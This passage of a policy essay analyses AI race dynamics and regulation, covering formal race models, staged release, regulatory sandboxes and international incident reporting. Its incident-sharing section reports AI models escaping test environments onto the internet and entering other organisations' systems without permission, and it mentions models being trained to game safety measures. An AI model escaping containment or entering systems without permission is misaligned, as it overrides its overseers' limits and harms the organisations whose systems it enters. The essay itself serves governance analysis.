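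Whether a country gains from loosening regulation depends on how quickly its lead fades. Suppose a lead is worth 3 in its first year and loosening causes accidents with harm worth 10. If the lead loses half its value every year, it is worth 6 in total, which is less than the harm. To break even, it must keep 70% of its value each year, since 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10. In the robotaxi example with a 20% learning curve, the leader kept only about 42% of its edge after a year. In frontier AI the gap has held steady, which favours loosening, but a three-month gap is probably worth much less per year than the word "dominance" suggests.

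Permissive deployment can also reduce harm at home overall. RAND argues that releasing self-driving cars early would save lives, and if so, a country should allow them whether or not it has a rival. Nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier models.

The table also assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that assumption in *Against racing to AGI* because they think racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If one state's loosening makes a strict rival loosen as well, the relevant comparison is between "both strict" and "both loose", and loosening is a mistake in all four cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning.

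### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower skill by choosing a lower safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

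When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses:

safety = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible skill, so skill matters more than corner-cutting when μ is large. Enmity, e, is how much a team loses if a rival wins safely, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If e falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. With five teams and e still at 0.5, the safety level falls to 0.4.

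Premise 4 matters to the race because if the follower can catch up within months, a state loses little if its rival wins. In that case e is low, and neither state has a reason to cut corners. Politicians who say only one country can win the race in effect raise e, and a government that believes them will take more risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's skill. Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result because they look at a different kind of information. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both rises as the more advanced firm goes further. They note that the players could be states as well as firms.

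Leaving aside how its rival might respond, a firm gains from continuing for another month if doing so raises all its later profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. If continuing raises profits by 2% and the chance of disaster is 1%, the firm continues. If the chance is 3%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. If the rival won't stop, the disaster still threatens both firms, and the firm that stops loses market share without removing the risk.

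When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the two percentages meet. If they find out very slowly, both may race until disaster. Each firm may also fear that its rival is the type that never stops, and when that fear is strong enough, every possible outcome in the model ends in disaster.

This risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If that is right for frontier AI, rules on public release, whether strict or loose, would have little effect on the worst outcomes. To prevent those outcomes, states would have to agree about training and internal use.

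The right rule may also change over time. *To regulate or not* (2019), another formal model, gives developers a choice between a slow, costly, safe process and a fast, unsafe one. In the model, when the prize is near, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. When it is far off, society can sometimes gain from more risk-taking.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of volunteers in a simplified race. Unsafe development paid more and moved faster, but added a risk that grew to as much as 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose it partly because their opponent had done so or because they feared falling behind, not only because they liked risk. Volunteers playing for small stakes are a weak guide to how governments behave, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. But the result fits the worry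 that telling a government it is losing will make it careless, whether or not that is true.

### Staged permission

A middle course would let a developer release a model to a few users first and to more as its record improves. Cities already do this with robotaxis. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 went through similar stages in 12 days, but nobody published the criteria the model had to meet before the government cleared it.

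To do this properly, a regulator would need a measure comparable to crashes per mile. One candidate is the number of times per million tasks that a model breaks into a system or otherwise exceeds its instructions. If the limit were one serious case per million tasks, RAND's formula would require about 3 million tasks without a serious case for 95% confidence. Ten thousand testers doing 20 tasks a day each would reach that in 15 days, so the delay could be short. The developer would have to log the tasks, and an independent party would have to check them for violations.

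There are several objections to staging. A company could train its model to do well on the measure, and a rule that requires thousands of monitored testers would favour large companies. Every new model would start with no record, and even a clean record couldn't rule out a rare catastrophe. Staging also fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Companies are discussing an agreement of their own. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers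 could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Altman and Brockman's limits would apply to development, where Fudenberg and Koh place the risk, rather than to public release.

### Regulatory test schemes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from fines. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have access to one. The White House recommended them in the Action Plan, on condition that participants share their data and results openly, which would spread the lessons to rivals.

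Sandboxes suit a medical assistant or a lending tool, where a regulator knows what a mistake looks like. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, so a regulator running a frontier sandbox would have to look for dangerous abilities instead, and would need staff and computers good enough to find them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had early access to several companies' models since May 2026, under voluntary agreements (EY). In the Senate talks, the main dispute is over who should run the tests. If the testing body can also block companies, they may share less with it, but without that power it can only warn.

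### Sharing incidents between countries

Frontier companies have had incidents worth sharing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar ones, according to Mascellino. All happened during tests, so a rule modelled on car crash reporting, which covers only public roads, would have missed them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory in Beijing.

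An international system for reporting incidents would need a common definition of an incident, a communication channel that works when governments are on bad terms, and some protection for companies that report honestly. Rivals have managed this before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed a convention that obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. Each had a selfish reason to sign, because an accident in another country could harm it.

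AI incidents are harder to share, because a detailed report of how a model broke into a network teaches others to do the same and reveals how capable the model is. In Armstrong's model, knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, quick news that a rival has stopped usually makes it safer. Governments could therefore start by sharing what went wrong and whether the developer paused, while withholding the attack method and the model's test scores. Neither the United States nor China has yet joined the Paris Call's promise to share alerts.
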